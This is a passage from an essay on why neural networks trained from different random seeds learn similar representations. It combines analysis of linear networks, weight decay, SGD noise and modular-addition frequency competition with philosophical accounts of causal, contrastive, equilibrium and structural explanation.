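Both a² and b² therefore change at the rate 2ab(s − ab), so their difference stays constant throughout training. If the path with s = 1 starts with weights of 0.1 and 0.05, their squares differ by 0.0075, and they end at about 1.002 and 0.998. If it starts with weights of 3 and 0, their squares differ by 9, and they end at about 3.02 and 0.33, close to the lopsided solution. Large starting weights can therefore permanently affect the representation, even when the network learns the task perfectly.

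Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, proved that two linear networks trained on the same data must have the same hidden similarity matrix if both solve the task with the smallest possible weights. They also trained pairs of networks and found that those starting from small random weights ended up with different neurons but nearly identical similarity matrices. In pairs that started from large random weights, both the neurons and the similarity matrices differed, although the networks had learned the same input–output map.

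When the weights are as small as the task allows, the hidden similarity matrix is the square root of the output similarity matrix, so the task determines the hidden geometry. The balanced network's hidden similarity is diag(4, 1), the square root of its output similarity, diag(16, 1). The lopsided network has the same output similarity, but its hidden similarity is diag(4, 9).

Language models show a similar pattern, though the evidence is only indirect. Bali and colleagues found that attention heads were less stable across seeds in layers with larger query weights (the weights that help determine where a head attends), so they tried weight decay. It made the heads more stable and their outputs smaller, but had no major effect on the stability of the residual stream. The linear theory may therefore not describe how weight decay works in transformers.

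### Networks that compute the same function

The balanced solution differs from the lopsided one in more than the size of its weights. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the complete set of solutions for two-layer linear networks, without assuming whitened inputs. In most of these solutions, the task barely constrains the hidden representation. For a task about items in a hierarchy, they found an exact solution in which the items' hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant.

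Accuracy on new data does not rule out such arbitrary representations, because a network can reach the lowest possible error with almost any hidden geometry. Resistance to input noise doesn't rule them out either, because the noise's effect on the output depends only on the product W₂W₁.

Noise in the weights increases the error more in the lopsided network than in the balanced one. If every weight in the example receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average squared error rises by about 0.20 in the balanced network and 0.34 in the lopsided one. These increases are in the ratio 10 to 17.1, as are the two networks' sums of squared weights. Braun and colleagues proved that, for whitened inputs, the solutions most robust to such noise are the ones with the smallest weights.

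Researchers altered ReLU networks trained to recognise handwritten digits by rescaling some neurons, duplicating others or adding idle ones, in ways that left every output unchanged. When they added noise to the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals. Duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

This shows an advantage of some solutions, but not that training finds them. The analysis doesn't assume any particular learning algorithm.

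### Simple functions first

The balanced and lopsided networks compute the same function, but networks that compute different functions can often fit the same training data too. Suppose a network with one layer is trained only on the input (1, 1), with a target output of 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example. Because the inputs are equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. From (0, 0) it reaches (1, 1), the solution with the smallest weights. From (3, −2) it reaches (3.5, −1.5). For the new input (1, 0), the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 3.5. If the starting weights were small, all seeds would lead to nearly the same solution.

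Deep networks also have a preference that comes from the order in which they learn. Any linear map splits into separate input–output associations, each with a strength called its singular value. In diag(4, 1) the strengths are 4 and 1. Saxe and colleagues solved for how each association grows in a two-layer network with small starting weights:

a(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The time needed to learn an association is roughly (τ/s)·log(s/a₀), where s is its final strength, a₀ is its small starting strength, and τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. If a₀ is 0.001, the association of strength 4 takes about 2.1τ and the one of strength 1 takes 6.9τ. When the first is almost fully learned, the second has reached a strength of only about 0.06. If training stopped then, the network would have learned a simpler function, with one association instead of two.

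Different seeds learn the associations in the same order because the order depends mainly on the data. Making both starting strengths ten times larger reduces the learning times to about 1.5τ and 4.6τ, but the stronger association is still learned first. If training stops early, all the runs will have learned much the same simple function.

The same pattern appears in a nonlinear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. Its representation first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual species. Saxe and colleagues reproduced this sequence with their exact solution for linear networks. Broad distinctions affect many properties at once, so they have larger singular values.

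What counts as simple also depends on the architecture. In a linear network with one layer of weights, the stronger association takes 8.3τ to learn and the weaker one takes 6.9τ, so the stronger one is no longer learned first. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* cites earlier work showing that adding layers favours maps with few independent associations. Large nonlinear networks have no equally clear measure of simplicity, so it is hard to predict which function training should favour across all seeds.

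### Averaging over many neurons

Width can make runs agree through averaging. In an untrained layer, the similarity of two inputs is an average over random neurons, so it varies less between seeds as the layer gets wider. For two inputs of length 1 with a dot product of 0.5, and Gaussian weights with variance 1, the similarity typically varies by about 0.11 with 100 neurons and 0.011 with 10,000.

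In a suitably scaled wide network, the runs stay similar during training, at least at first. Each neuron's updates depend on its own weights and on the network's errors, and the errors depend on all the neurons' combined output. If that output is almost the same in every run, neurons in different runs that start with the same weights receive almost the same updates. As the width goes to infinity, the output and the similarities between inputs change in the same way in every run, even though each neuron remains random.

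Whether a very wide network learns features depends on how its weights scale with width. Simon and colleagues list "lazy" and "rich" learning among the limits that theorists study. In the lazy limit, the features barely move from their random starting values, so runs from different seeds agree without having learned any features. In the rich, or feature-learning, limit, training still changes the features however wide the network gets, so only this limit can explain why different runs learn similar features.

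*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) tested how closely real networks follow this limit. Early in training, wide networks of different widths had identical loss curves and made the same predictions on individual test examples. On CIFAR-5m, a large set of small images, the loss curves and predictions of networks of realistic width continued to match throughout training. Their internal representations were also consistent across large widths.

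On harder tasks, such as ImageNet and language modelling, and later in training, differences between widths grew. The study separates two causes:

- The output varies with the starting weights, with a variance inversely proportional to width. A network four times as wide has half the typical deviation. Averaging the outputs of several networks removes this variation.
- Narrow networks also have a systematic error, because even an average over many of them performs worse than a single wide network.

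Networks trained from different seeds differ only because of the variation that comes from their starting weights. The systematic error affects every network of a given width in the same way, so it can cause differences between narrow and wide networks but not between two networks of the same width.

Averaging helps explain why Morcos and colleagues found that wider image classifiers were more similar across seeds. Constraints from the task could not easily explain this. Averaging also fits Brown and colleagues' finding that individual neurons matched no better in wider networks, since the averages can become more consistent across seeds even if the neurons don't match one to one.

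### Noise in the training steps

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a small random batch of examples. If the labels contain noise, the updates keep pushing the weights around even after the network has learned the right map. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, show that this noise, together with the finite size of the steps, acts approximately like an extra penalty. With a learning rate of η, SGD behaves like smooth gradient descent on

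average loss + (η/4) · (average squared size of the batch gradient)

The first layer's gradient grows with the second layer's weights, because errors pass back through them, and the second layer's gradient grows with the hidden activations. In the example, with equal label noise in both outputs, the penalty is proportional to the sum of squared weights, so the penalties of the balanced and lopsided networks are again in the ratio 10 to 17.1.

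The lopsided network can reduce its penalty without changing its outputs. On the path with weights 3 and 1/3, multiply the first weight by c and divide the second by c. The path's share of the penalty is then proportional to

9c² + 1/(9c²)

This is lowest at c = 1/3, where both weights equal 1. Smooth gradient descent preserves the difference between the squared weights, but SGD noise gradually removes it. So in principle, with enough training, noise can make runs agree even if they started from large weights.

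Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, extend this to deep linear networks. They prove that if two networks each reach a solution with the smallest gradient penalty among those that fit the task as well as possible, every hidden layer of one matches every hidden layer of the other, up to a rotation and an overall scale. The networks may have different depths, widths and starting weights. Their inputs may be different linear transformations of the same data, and each network may have fixed linear layers before and after the part that learns, as long as no information is lost.

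Suppose network A receives (x₁, x₂) and network B receives (x₁, 4x₂), and both must output (4x₁, x₂). Weight decay gives A the hidden activations (2x₁, x₂) and B the hidden activations (2x₁, 2x₂), up to rotation, so the activations differ in geometry. With equal label noise in both outputs, SGD noise instead gives both networks hidden activations proportional to (2x₁, x₂).

Ziyin and Chuang conclude that weight decay breaks the perfect agreement. This doesn't conflict with the evidence that weight decay helps seeds agree, because runs that differ only in seed receive the same inputs.

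Huh and colleagues had suggested that models converge because of greater capacity, a preference for simplicity or training on many tasks. None of these explains the convergence in Ziyin and Chuang's proof, because all the competing solutions compute the same function. A preference for simplicity can therefore narrow down which function a network learns, while noise can narrow down how the network represents it.

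The proof describes the best solutions under the modified loss, but doesn't show that SGD reaches them. The extra penalty shrinks with the learning rate, so a very small learning rate requires very long training. Some of the best solutions are also so sharply curved that SGD cannot settle there with steps of a realistic size. The proof also requires the label noise to be independent of the inputs and every hidden layer to be wide enough to carry the whole map. Transforming the labels differently for the two networks breaks the agreement.

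The proof's most serious limit is that it covers only linear networks. It relies on the freedom to apply any invertible linear map between two layers, which a ReLU takes away. Ziyin and colleagues show that in ReLU networks the same noise balances the gradients of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. This balance determines the neuron's scale but not which feature it detects. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) describes extending the proof to nonlinear networks as an important next step.

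The experiments offer some support beyond the linear case. Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks on handwritten digits, applying a different random transformation to each network's inputs. Every pair of hidden layers across the two networks aligned closely, whether the networks were linear or used a smooth nonlinear function. In a ResNet-18, the gradients grew when the researchers first lowered the learning rate, as the theory predicts if a high learning rate penalises large gradients. Two vision transformers of different sizes also had partly aligned layers, but that comparison didn't test whether noise was the cause.

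In the linear case, SGD noise cannot explain why individual neurons match, because rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the penalty. Adam uses a separate step size for each weight, so the penalty would depend on the choice of axes. This could make some axes more likely than others, but McCann found that the rotations between runs of Pythia-70m were indistinguishable from random ones, so any such effect in that model is probably weak.

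### When several solutions are equally good

*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* notes that a network with too few hidden neurons to learn every association learns only the strongest ones. For example, with one hidden neuron and the target diag(4, 1), every successful run learns the association of strength 4, so the runs agree.

If the target is diag(1, 1), the two associations are equally strong and a single neuron can represent any one direction equally well. One run might keep the first input and another the second, giving them a CKA of zero. Weight decay cannot break this tie, because all the solutions have a sum of squared weights of 2. SGD noise cannot break it either if the inputs and the label noise have no preferred direction. When training starts from small weights, the neuron ends up with whichever direction its starting weights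 favoured.

Modular addition has a similar tie, since all 56 frequencies are interchangeable in the task. If an infinitely wide network started with the same symmetry and trained deterministically, it would have to use every frequency equally. Networks of ordinary size learn different subsets of the frequencies from different seeds, so small random differences between the frequencies at the start probably grow during training instead of averaging out.

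## What can the history of a training run explain?

Small random differences at the start of training seem to determine which frequencies a clock network ends up with. This explains the frequencies by earlier events. The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that every explanation of an event gives some information about its causal history, meaning its causes, their causes, and so on.

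In Lewis's example of a car crash, the road was icy, a tyre was bald, the driver was drunk and the corner was blind. People who name different items as "the cause" don't really disagree, because the crash's causal history includes all of them and each person picks the part that interests them. Information about a causal history can also be abstract or negative. If a CIA man was present when a dignitary dropped dead, "just coincidence" is informative because it rules out a plot.

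Nobody could give the whole history of a crash, but we can come much closer with a training run. A record of every weight in Pythia-160M after each of its 143,000 training steps would contain about 23 trillion numbers, yet it would still be a poor explanation. Lewis notes that an explanation can fail because it gives people more than they can handle, or because it covers a part of the history they weren't asking about.

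### Why this rather than that?

Which part of the history matters depends on the question. Many why-questions are about why one thing happened rather than particular alternatives, called the contrast class. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years. But if other countries had the same drought, it doesn't explain why the famine happened in India rather than there. India's failure to store food might explain that.

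When explaining why one thing happened rather than another, Lewis leaves out anything that would also have been part of the alternative's history. He went to Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him. He also went because he likes places with good friends, but he leaves that out because it would equally have been a reason to go to Oxford.

Suppose a clock network learns frequency 14 but not 15. The addition table, the architecture and the learning rule are all part of its history, but they would also have been part of the history of a run that learned 15, so they don't explain why this network learned 14 instead. A strong signal at frequency 14 in the starting weights might explain it.

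Lipton found a gap in Lewis's rule. If Oxford had invited Lewis too, the invitation from Monash would still satisfy the rule, because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, but it would not explain his choice. The same problem arises here because a network can learn both 14 and 15. A strong starting signal at 14 satisfies the rule even if the signal at 15 was just as strong. Lipton therefore requires an actual difference between the two cases, which *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes him as defining as a cause of the outcome and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of the alternative. Here, that difference must be an advantage that 14 had and 15 lacked.

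Lewis also thought that nobody can explain why a truly random process had one result rather than another, because the history would have been the same either way. This doesn't apply to ordinary training runs, because the computer calculates its "random" numbers from the seed. If two runs with the same data and settings learn different frequencies, something earlier in the computation must have differed.

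A separate question is why runs learn frequencies at all, rather than getting the sums right some other way, such as memorising the table. Runs learn frequencies whatever their seed, so the details of one run's starting weights can't explain this. The obvious candidates are the task, the architecture and the learning rule, which were irrelevant to whether a run learned frequency 14 or 15.

Researchers who trace a model's behaviour to its training data face a similar choice. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper urging AI researchers to study training, distinguishes two kinds of method. Some estimate what would happen if researchers reshuffled the data and trained again, while others estimate how each example affected one particular model. The results can differ because later examples have more influence, and the paper criticises researchers for often confusing the two.

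### Why the task can't prefer frequency 14

If the network trains on the whole addition table for the 113-hour clock, a symmetry of modular addition implies that the choice between 14 and 15 must depend on something that varies between runs.

1. Relabel every number n as 7n, wrapping round at 113. Because 113 is prime, no two numbers get the same new label.
2. The relabelled table is still the addition table, because if a + b = c then 7a + 7b = 7c. For example, 50 + 80 = 17 becomes 11 + 108 = 6, which is also correct.
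3. A network with frequency 14 puts the number n at 14n/113 of a turn. Now build a second network by giving each number n the weights that belonged to 7n in the first. It puts n at 98n/113 of a turn, which is the mirror image of 15n/113 because 98 = 113 − 15. The second network therefore uses frequency 15.
4. The computer draws every number's starting weights from the same distribution, so the rearranged starting weights are exactly as likely as the originals. If the first set leads to frequency 14, the second leads to 15.

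Every start that leads to frequency 14 therefore has an equally likely counterpart that leads to frequency 15, so the two have the same chance of being learned. The same argument works for any two of the 56 frequencies, with a different multiplier in place of 7.

The modulus must be prime for all the frequencies to be interchangeable. On a 12-hour clock, frequency 6 separates only odd numbers from even ones, while frequency 1 separates all twelve. No relabelling of this kind turns one into the other, so the task could favour frequency 1. The network must also receive each number as an arbitrary symbol. If it received the numbers as written digits, relabelling them would change the problem.

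The argument is more limited for sets of frequencies. Multiplying by 7 turns the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} into {7, 14, 21, 28, 35}, but no multiplier turns it into {1, 2, 3, 4, 6}. The 3,819,816 possible sets of five fall into 68,211 families of 56. Sets in the same family are equally likely, but the task may make some families more likely than others. So the task might partly explain why a run learned one set rather than another, even though it doesn't explain why the run learned 14 rather than 15.

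In many experiments, the network trains on only part of the table. Relabelling usually changes which sums are in that part, so the sample can favour one frequency. The order of the examples can too, if the network sees them in small batches. If a network learns frequency 14 rather than 15, the cause must therefore be the starting weights, the training sample or the order of the examples.

### Changing the starting weights

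Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, tested how much the starting weights matter. Their networks typically kept only three to five frequencies. For each of ten sets of starting embeddings for the numbers, the researchers trained 50 networks with different random choices for everything else. The stronger a frequency's signal in the starting embeddings, the more often the networks kept it, with a correlation of 0.85.

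They then took one frequency in a random embedding, made its signal stronger or weaker, and trained the network as usual. A frequency that started much stronger than the rest survived almost every time, and one that started much weaker rarely did. This is the kind of difference that Lipton's condition requires. Because the researchers made the change themselves, they could rule out other properties of the embedding as the cause.

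The starting signal doesn't fully determine which frequencies survive, though. In a third experiment, the researchers made two frequencies strong and all the others almost zero. The strongest always survived, but sometimes the other strong one faded and a near-zero frequency grew instead, which the researchers didn't explain.

Frequencies whose signal grew faster, or shrank less, in the first few steps also survived more often. A simple classifier that used both the signal and its early rate of change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy, but always guessing that a frequency won't survive may do just as well. With a modulus of 59, which the paper used in at least one experiment, there are 29 frequencies. If four survive, that guess is right 86% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless the researchers balanced the two groups.

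He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain why a small early advantage matters so much. They trained on the whole table, so the training sample could not favour a frequency. In their analysis, each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies, and early in training each one grows at these approximate rates:

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D, dβ/dt = pα² cos D

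Here α and β are the sizes of the frequency's wave in the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, p is the modulus, and D measures how far out of step the two waves are. The growth rates contain products of the sizes, so a frequency that starts larger grows disproportionately faster. A frequency also grows faster if its two waves start in step, because cos D is then close to 1.

Suppose two frequencies in one neuron have their waves in step, with α equal to √2 times β. The second equation then becomes dβ/dt = 2pβ². If β starts at 1.0 for one frequency and 1.1 for the other, in some small unit, the larger reaches 11 when the smaller has reached only 5.5, so a 10% lead has grown to a factor of two. The equations hold only while the network's outputs are still small. They were derived by He and colleagues for neurons that square their input, but the main experiments used ReLU neurons and showed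 the same single-frequency pattern.

Their main network had 512 neurons and a modulus of 23, which allowed 11 frequencies. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, but the network as a whole used all 11. If each neuron were equally likely to learn any of them, each frequency would get about 47 neurons, and the chance of any being left out would be negligible. We can therefore look to a particular neuron's starting weights to explain why it learned frequency 5 rather than 6, but the network as a whole learned both, so there is no such difference to explain. Ding and colleagues similarly found that more frequencies survived when the embeddings had more dimensions. In a larger network, history can explain less about which frequencies the network learns, even if the frequency each neuron learns still depends on its starting weights.

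### Running the same run twice

Lipton argues that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself. To learn what caused Smith's illness, we would want to know what else would have been different if he were healthy. We can't observe that, so we compare him with Jones, who is similar but healthy. Researchers can get much closer to the ideal with a training run, because they can save it partway through and continue it twice, changing one thing the second time.

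Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, did this with image classifiers. They trained a network for a while, made two copies, and trained both to the end with the same data in different random orders. Then they tested the networks that lie on a straight line between the two final sets of weights:

w(t) = (1 − t)·w_A + t·w_B, for t between 0 and 1

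When two copies of a standard image classifier split at the start of training, networks midway along the line between their final weights had much higher error than the copies themselves. When the copies split after a certain point early in training, the error stayed low along the whole line, so both had ended in the same connected region of low loss.

This test is demanding because two networks that compute the same function can fail it if their neurons are in a different order, as with the two-neuron networks whose average always outputs zero. In copies that split late enough, the shared training has probably already fixed which neuron does what. After that early point, the order of the data still affects the final weights, but it no longer determines which region they end up in. So to explain why a run ended in one region rather than another, researchers mainly need the starting weights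 and the early part of training.

The region can also affect what a language model has learned. Suppose a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It could use the sentences' meanings, or it could check whether they contain the same words. Both methods may do well on ordinary test sentences. But a model that only compares words would wrongly conclude that "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the judge", because both sentences contain the same words.

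Biderman and colleagues cite studies by Zhao and colleagues (2024) and Juneja and colleagues (2023) of training runs that differed in their random choices. The runs fell into clusters that generalised differently, each in a different region of low loss. Models with equal scores on ordinary tests can therefore have learned different rules. The random choices mattered most near the threshold where a new ability emerges. This suggests that the seed has the most influence when the data and training settings don't clearly favour one rule, as with the tied frequencies in modular addition.

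### Do interpretability claims need evidence from training?

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers spend too much time describing finished models and too little finding out how the models came to be that way. They think explaining why a model gave a particular output is useful but scientifically limited, and that researchers should also ask why the model developed the behaviour. They say interpretability claims can be misleading without confirmation from training and from several settings.

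Their main example is selective neurons, which respond only to inputs of a particular class. These neurons once seemed a promising way to understand networks because each appeared to have a clear meaning. But Leavitt and Morcos (2021) found that they damaged performance, and Ranadive and colleagues (2023) later found that they were left over from early training. Someone who studied only the finished network could have mistaken this by-product of training for an important part of how the network works.

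The argument is convincing for claims about where a feature came from. Even saying that a network "learned" a feature is such a claim, because it implies that training produced the feature. SAE latents can be easy to describe even in an untrained network, so researchers who say a feature was learned should at least compare the trained network with an untrained one.

The argument is weaker for claims about what a finished network does. If researchers remove frequency 14 from a clock network and its accuracy collapses, they have good evidence that the network uses that frequency, however the frequency got there. Similarly, researchers found that selective neurons were harmful before they knew where the neurons came from. The training history then explained why a network would have harmful neurons at all.

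Watching a run develop isn't always enough, either. Many things change at about the same time early in training, so two changes can coincide without one causing the other. In Trott's Pythia runs, for instance, any ability that improved around when previous-token attention appeared would seem to be connected with it.

Changing when a structure appears is a better test. Chen and colleagues (2024), whose work Biderman and colleagues describe, noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal structure that reflects syntax and later improve sharply at grammar. They changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it helped cause the improvement. If both changes had simply depended on how much text the model had been trained on, moving one should not have affected the other. The main worry with such experiments is that whatever shifts the structure might also affect grammar directly.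 The result also explains only one step within a run, not why runs from different seeds would develop the structure.

Some sceptics think that training is too random for a theory to be possible. Biderman and colleagues reply that thermodynamics and genetics have made progress on random processes with statistics. This is a good answer, but it doesn't particularly support studying individual runs, since thermodynamics doesn't follow individual molecules.

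### What a thousand histories leave out

Lewis's account extends from single events to kinds of event. To explain why struck matches light, he says, we describe what the histories of many lit matches have in common, such as friction, small hot spots and the release of oxygen. Skow's defence of causal explanation, *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?*, connects particular and general explanations in the same way. The analysis by He and colleagues describes something that the histories of clock networks have in common, a competition between frequencies within the neurons of every run.

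In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked for a shared history across training runs of a small language model with two layers and 16 attention heads. They trained it from four seeds, each with different starting weights and a different data order. For many tokens in context, they measured how strongly each head's weights were involved in predicting or suppressing the token. This gave 16 numbers per token, which they reduced to a position on a map. During training, tokens that continued a repeated sequence separated from the others, as did spaces and line breaks. The maps looked very similar for all four seeds, both as they developed and at the end of training.

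The comparison between seeds is mostly visual, and the mapping method is known to distort large-scale distances. The researchers also only observed these runs, without intervening in them. Even a perfect record of the four histories wouldn't explain why runs with different starting weights developed in such similar ways.

Studying more runs doesn't close this gap. Suppose we had complete histories of a thousand clock networks, all of which learned to use frequencies. Each history would explain how one network got there, and together they would imply that all thousand agree, but not that the next run would do the same. We could list everything the histories have in common, including the addition table and perhaps the brand of the computer chips, but we couldn't determine from the list which items mattered.

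The copies in Frankle and colleagues' experiment end up in the same region because they were once the same network. Networks trained from different seeds were never the same network, and no run affects another. If their similarity isn't a coincidence, its cause must be something that would also have led other starting weights to a similar result. We can learn about that cause only by observing what happens from other starting weights or by proving what must happen.

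Plutynski (2005) draws a similar distinction in *Explanatory Unification and the Early Synthesis*, a paper on the history of evolutionary theory. She separates questions about particular events, such as why a ball fell, from questions about why something must hold in general. One of her general questions is why chance affects the genetic make-up of a small population more than that of a large one. The answer comes from probability theory, which also explains why ten tosses of a biased coin are less likely to reveal the bias than a hundred. The answer applies to any population whose members inherit traits in the right way, whatever happened to them individually.

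## Can the agreement be explained without tracing any path?

You can explain why a cup of coffee is at room temperature without knowing how it cooled. Potochnik's *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the example of coffee that is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit because it has sat for hours in a 70-degree office. It would be at 70 degrees whether it had started at 170 or 150. The same kind of explanation may work for networks that start from different weights and end up with similar features. Philosophers have several accounts of how an explanation can leave out the path, and they disagree about whether such explanations are still causal.

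### Many starting points, one outcome

The biologist R. A. Fisher explained why populations have about as many males as females. Suppose a generation has 40 males and 60 females, who have 120 children between them. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males average three children each and the females two. Parents who tend to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren. If their descendants inherit the tendency, males become more common until the advantage disappears at equal numbers. When females are scarcer, parents who tend to have daughters have the advantage instead. This explanation relies on the assumption that sons and daughters take the same parental effort to raise.

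Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, used Fisher's argument as his main example of an explanation that isn't causal. Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, quotes his reasoning, which is that a causal explanation would describe some earlier state of the population and the forces that moved it to its present one. Fisher's argument instead shows that the ratio would be one to one whichever of many histories had occurred.

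How much such an explanation can leave out depends on the equilibrium. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* sets out Sober's distinctions. An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. It is global if the system reaches it from any starting point, and local if the system reaches it only from a limited range of starting points. Even a global equilibrium may have exceptions, such as a population that starts all male. The more local the equilibrium, the more we have to say about where the system started.

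A linear network trained with weight decay fits this pattern closely. Take again a single path with weights a and b, whose product should be s. If weight decay has strength λ and the training steps are very small, the weights change at these rates:

da/dt = b(s − ab) − λa, db/dt = a(s − ab) − λb

Multiply the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b, then subtract. The terms containing s cancel, which leaves

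d(a² − b²)/dt = −2λ(a² − b²)

The difference between the squared weights therefore shrinks exponentially wherever the weights start. Suppose s is 1 and λ is 0.01. If the weights start at 3 and 0, the difference falls from 9 to about 0.02 by time 300, and both weights end at 0.995. Weights that start at 0.1 and 0.05 end there too. The exceptions are weights that start as exact opposites, such as 0.5 and −0.5, which shrink to zero, so the path learns nothing.

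Here the equal weights correspond to the one-to-one sex ratio, and the starting weights correspond to the ratio in some earlier century. Without weight decay this explanation fails, because the difference between the squared weights never changes.

In a wider hidden layer, the equilibrium is a set of balanced solutions that differ by rotations. Runs settle at different points in this set, like marbles that come to rest at the same height but at different places in a circular gutter. The equilibrium explains what the points have in common, but not the individual neurons.

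Frequencies in clock networks compete in the opposite way to the sexes in Fisher's argument, where selection favours the rarer one. Early in training, the frequency that is already stronger in a neuron grows faster, so an even mixture of two frequencies is an unstable equilibrium. This helps explain why each neuron ends up with a single frequency, whatever mixture it starts with, but not which frequency it is.

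An explanation based on local equilibria also has to include some of the training history. To explain why one of Frankle and colleagues' runs ended in one region of low loss rather than another, researchers would have to describe its early training in almost as much detail as a full history would.

Training may also end before a large model reaches equilibrium. In one of He and colleagues' GPT-2 models, the influence of the best pair of heads was still changing in the second half of training. For such a model, an equilibrium explanation can apply only to properties that have stopped changing.

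### Roles and the neurons that fill them

Another kind of explanation starts from limits on how the parts of a system can combine. Haslanger's *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2015) develops this idea from an example by the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher of 50 students decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A because it is the best in the class. The quality of her exam doesn't fully explain her grade, because she wouldn't have got the A if another student had written a better one.

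If the teacher graded each student separately, there would be 3⁵⁰ possible combinations of grades, or about 7 × 10²³. The grading rule allows only about 3 × 10¹⁵ of them, all with exactly one A. The rule therefore explains why exactly one student got an A, and comparing the exams explains why that student was Mary.

Haslanger generalises this by separating a position in a structure from whatever occupies it. She gives the example of a dog treat inside a ball that rolls into a gully. The treat would have ended up there whether it was beef or bacon, and even if the throw had been slightly different. It is in the gully because it was in the ball and the ball rolled there.

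In a network, the positions are roles such as "curve detector", and the occupiers are particular neurons. If the task and architecture require some neuron to detect curves, they explain why every run has a curve detector, while the history of a particular run explains why neuron 17 fills that role in that run. Similarly, an induction circuit needs a previous-token attention head, but the layer where that head forms can vary from run to run.

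The analogy is limited because Garfinkel's teacher announces the rule, whereas researchers have to show that a network is under a comparable constraint. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem shows this for tasks that need nearly all of a layer's neurons, since any successful network must then fill nearly all the same roles. Few neurons in GPT-2 have close matches in other runs, so any such constraint there must be loose. A recurring feature isn't necessarily required by the task, because training could favour it even if others would work equally well.

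Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, criticises Haslanger's emphasis on wholes and parts. In an example Ross takes from Haslanger, Jason loses his factory job because the city cancels the only bus that would get him there on time. Jason is part of a city with a transport system, but he is also part of a family and a church, and those don't explain why he lost his job. Ross argues that a social structure explains an outcome when it acts as a causal constraint, which limits or guides what other causes can bring about. She borrows an example from Fred Dretske in which a switch is wired to either a light or a bell. Flipping the switch triggers an effect, and the wiring determines whether the light turns on or the bell rings.

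Her criticism also applies to neural networks. Every neuron is part of a network, including those that appear in only one run, so being part of a network can't explain why some neurons recur. The architecture, the data and the optimiser's settings are better candidates for the role of the wiring, and researchers can change them to see what happens. For example, LSTMs did not learn number embeddings that a linear classifier could sort by remainder until researchers added residual connections. This is direct evidence that the architecture constrained what training on the same text could produce.

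### Details that make no difference

In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) ask how a very simplified model can explain the behaviour of real systems that it barely resembles. They argue that its explanatory power comes from showing why the details that distinguish the systems are irrelevant to their large-scale behaviour, rather than from the features it shares with those systems. Physicists call a set of systems that behave alike in this way a universality class. In a later paper, *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, Rice stresses that members of such a class can have very different causes and mechanisms. "Universality" has a different meaning here than in the universality hypothesis about features.

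The particular draw of starting weights is the obvious candidate for a detail that doesn't matter in training runs. In a wide, untrained linear layer, averaging over many neurons makes one draw nearly equivalent to another, and even the shape of the distribution doesn't matter. If a neuron's weights w are coin flips, +1 or −1, instead of draws from a bell curve, the expected value of (w·x)(w·x′) for inputs x and x′ is still x·x′, because the calculation uses only the weights' mean of 0, their variance of 1 and their independence. But the size of the weights does matter, since doubling them all quadruples the expected value.

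This calculation involves no training, so it can't explain learned features. The natural minimal model for those is an infinitely wide network whose features still change during training. But in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, the agreement between widths was weaker on harder tasks such as language modelling, so width sometimes matters.

Linear networks are a less secure minimal model. Saxe and colleagues used them to reproduce the order in which a nonlinear network learned its distinctions. That resemblance is encouraging, but Batterman and Rice also require an explanation of why the nonlinear function makes no difference to the order of learning, and nobody has given one for deep networks in general.

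Marc Lange objects to the whole account in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”* (2015). He points out that the model is supposed to explain the real system and not the other way round, but if all that matters is that both belong to the same class, the real system seems to explain the model equally well. He also argues that the account risks becoming a version of the view it rejects, on which a model explains by sharing the right features with its target.

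The objection about common features is persuasive for training runs. The coin-flip calculation works because every run has independent weights with the same mean and variance, and the details wouldn't average out without these shared features. Defenders of minimal models could reply that they want to explain a pattern across many systems, not the behaviour of one system. Such a pattern is what needs explaining here, but the explanation still has to assume the shared features.

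Even so, a list of shared features isn't enough, because runs that start from large weights can share their data, architecture and learning rule and still end up with different representations. The explanation also has to show that the differences between runs lose their influence, as Batterman and Rice rightly argue. Their main tool from physics is the renormalization group, which identifies the properties that still matter as the description of a system becomes coarser. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) argues that this method cannot by itself answer the questions on which their account depends. In neural networks, theorists can sometimes show more directly that differences lose their influence, as with the shrinking difference between squared weights.

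### Is leaving out the path the same as leaving out causes?

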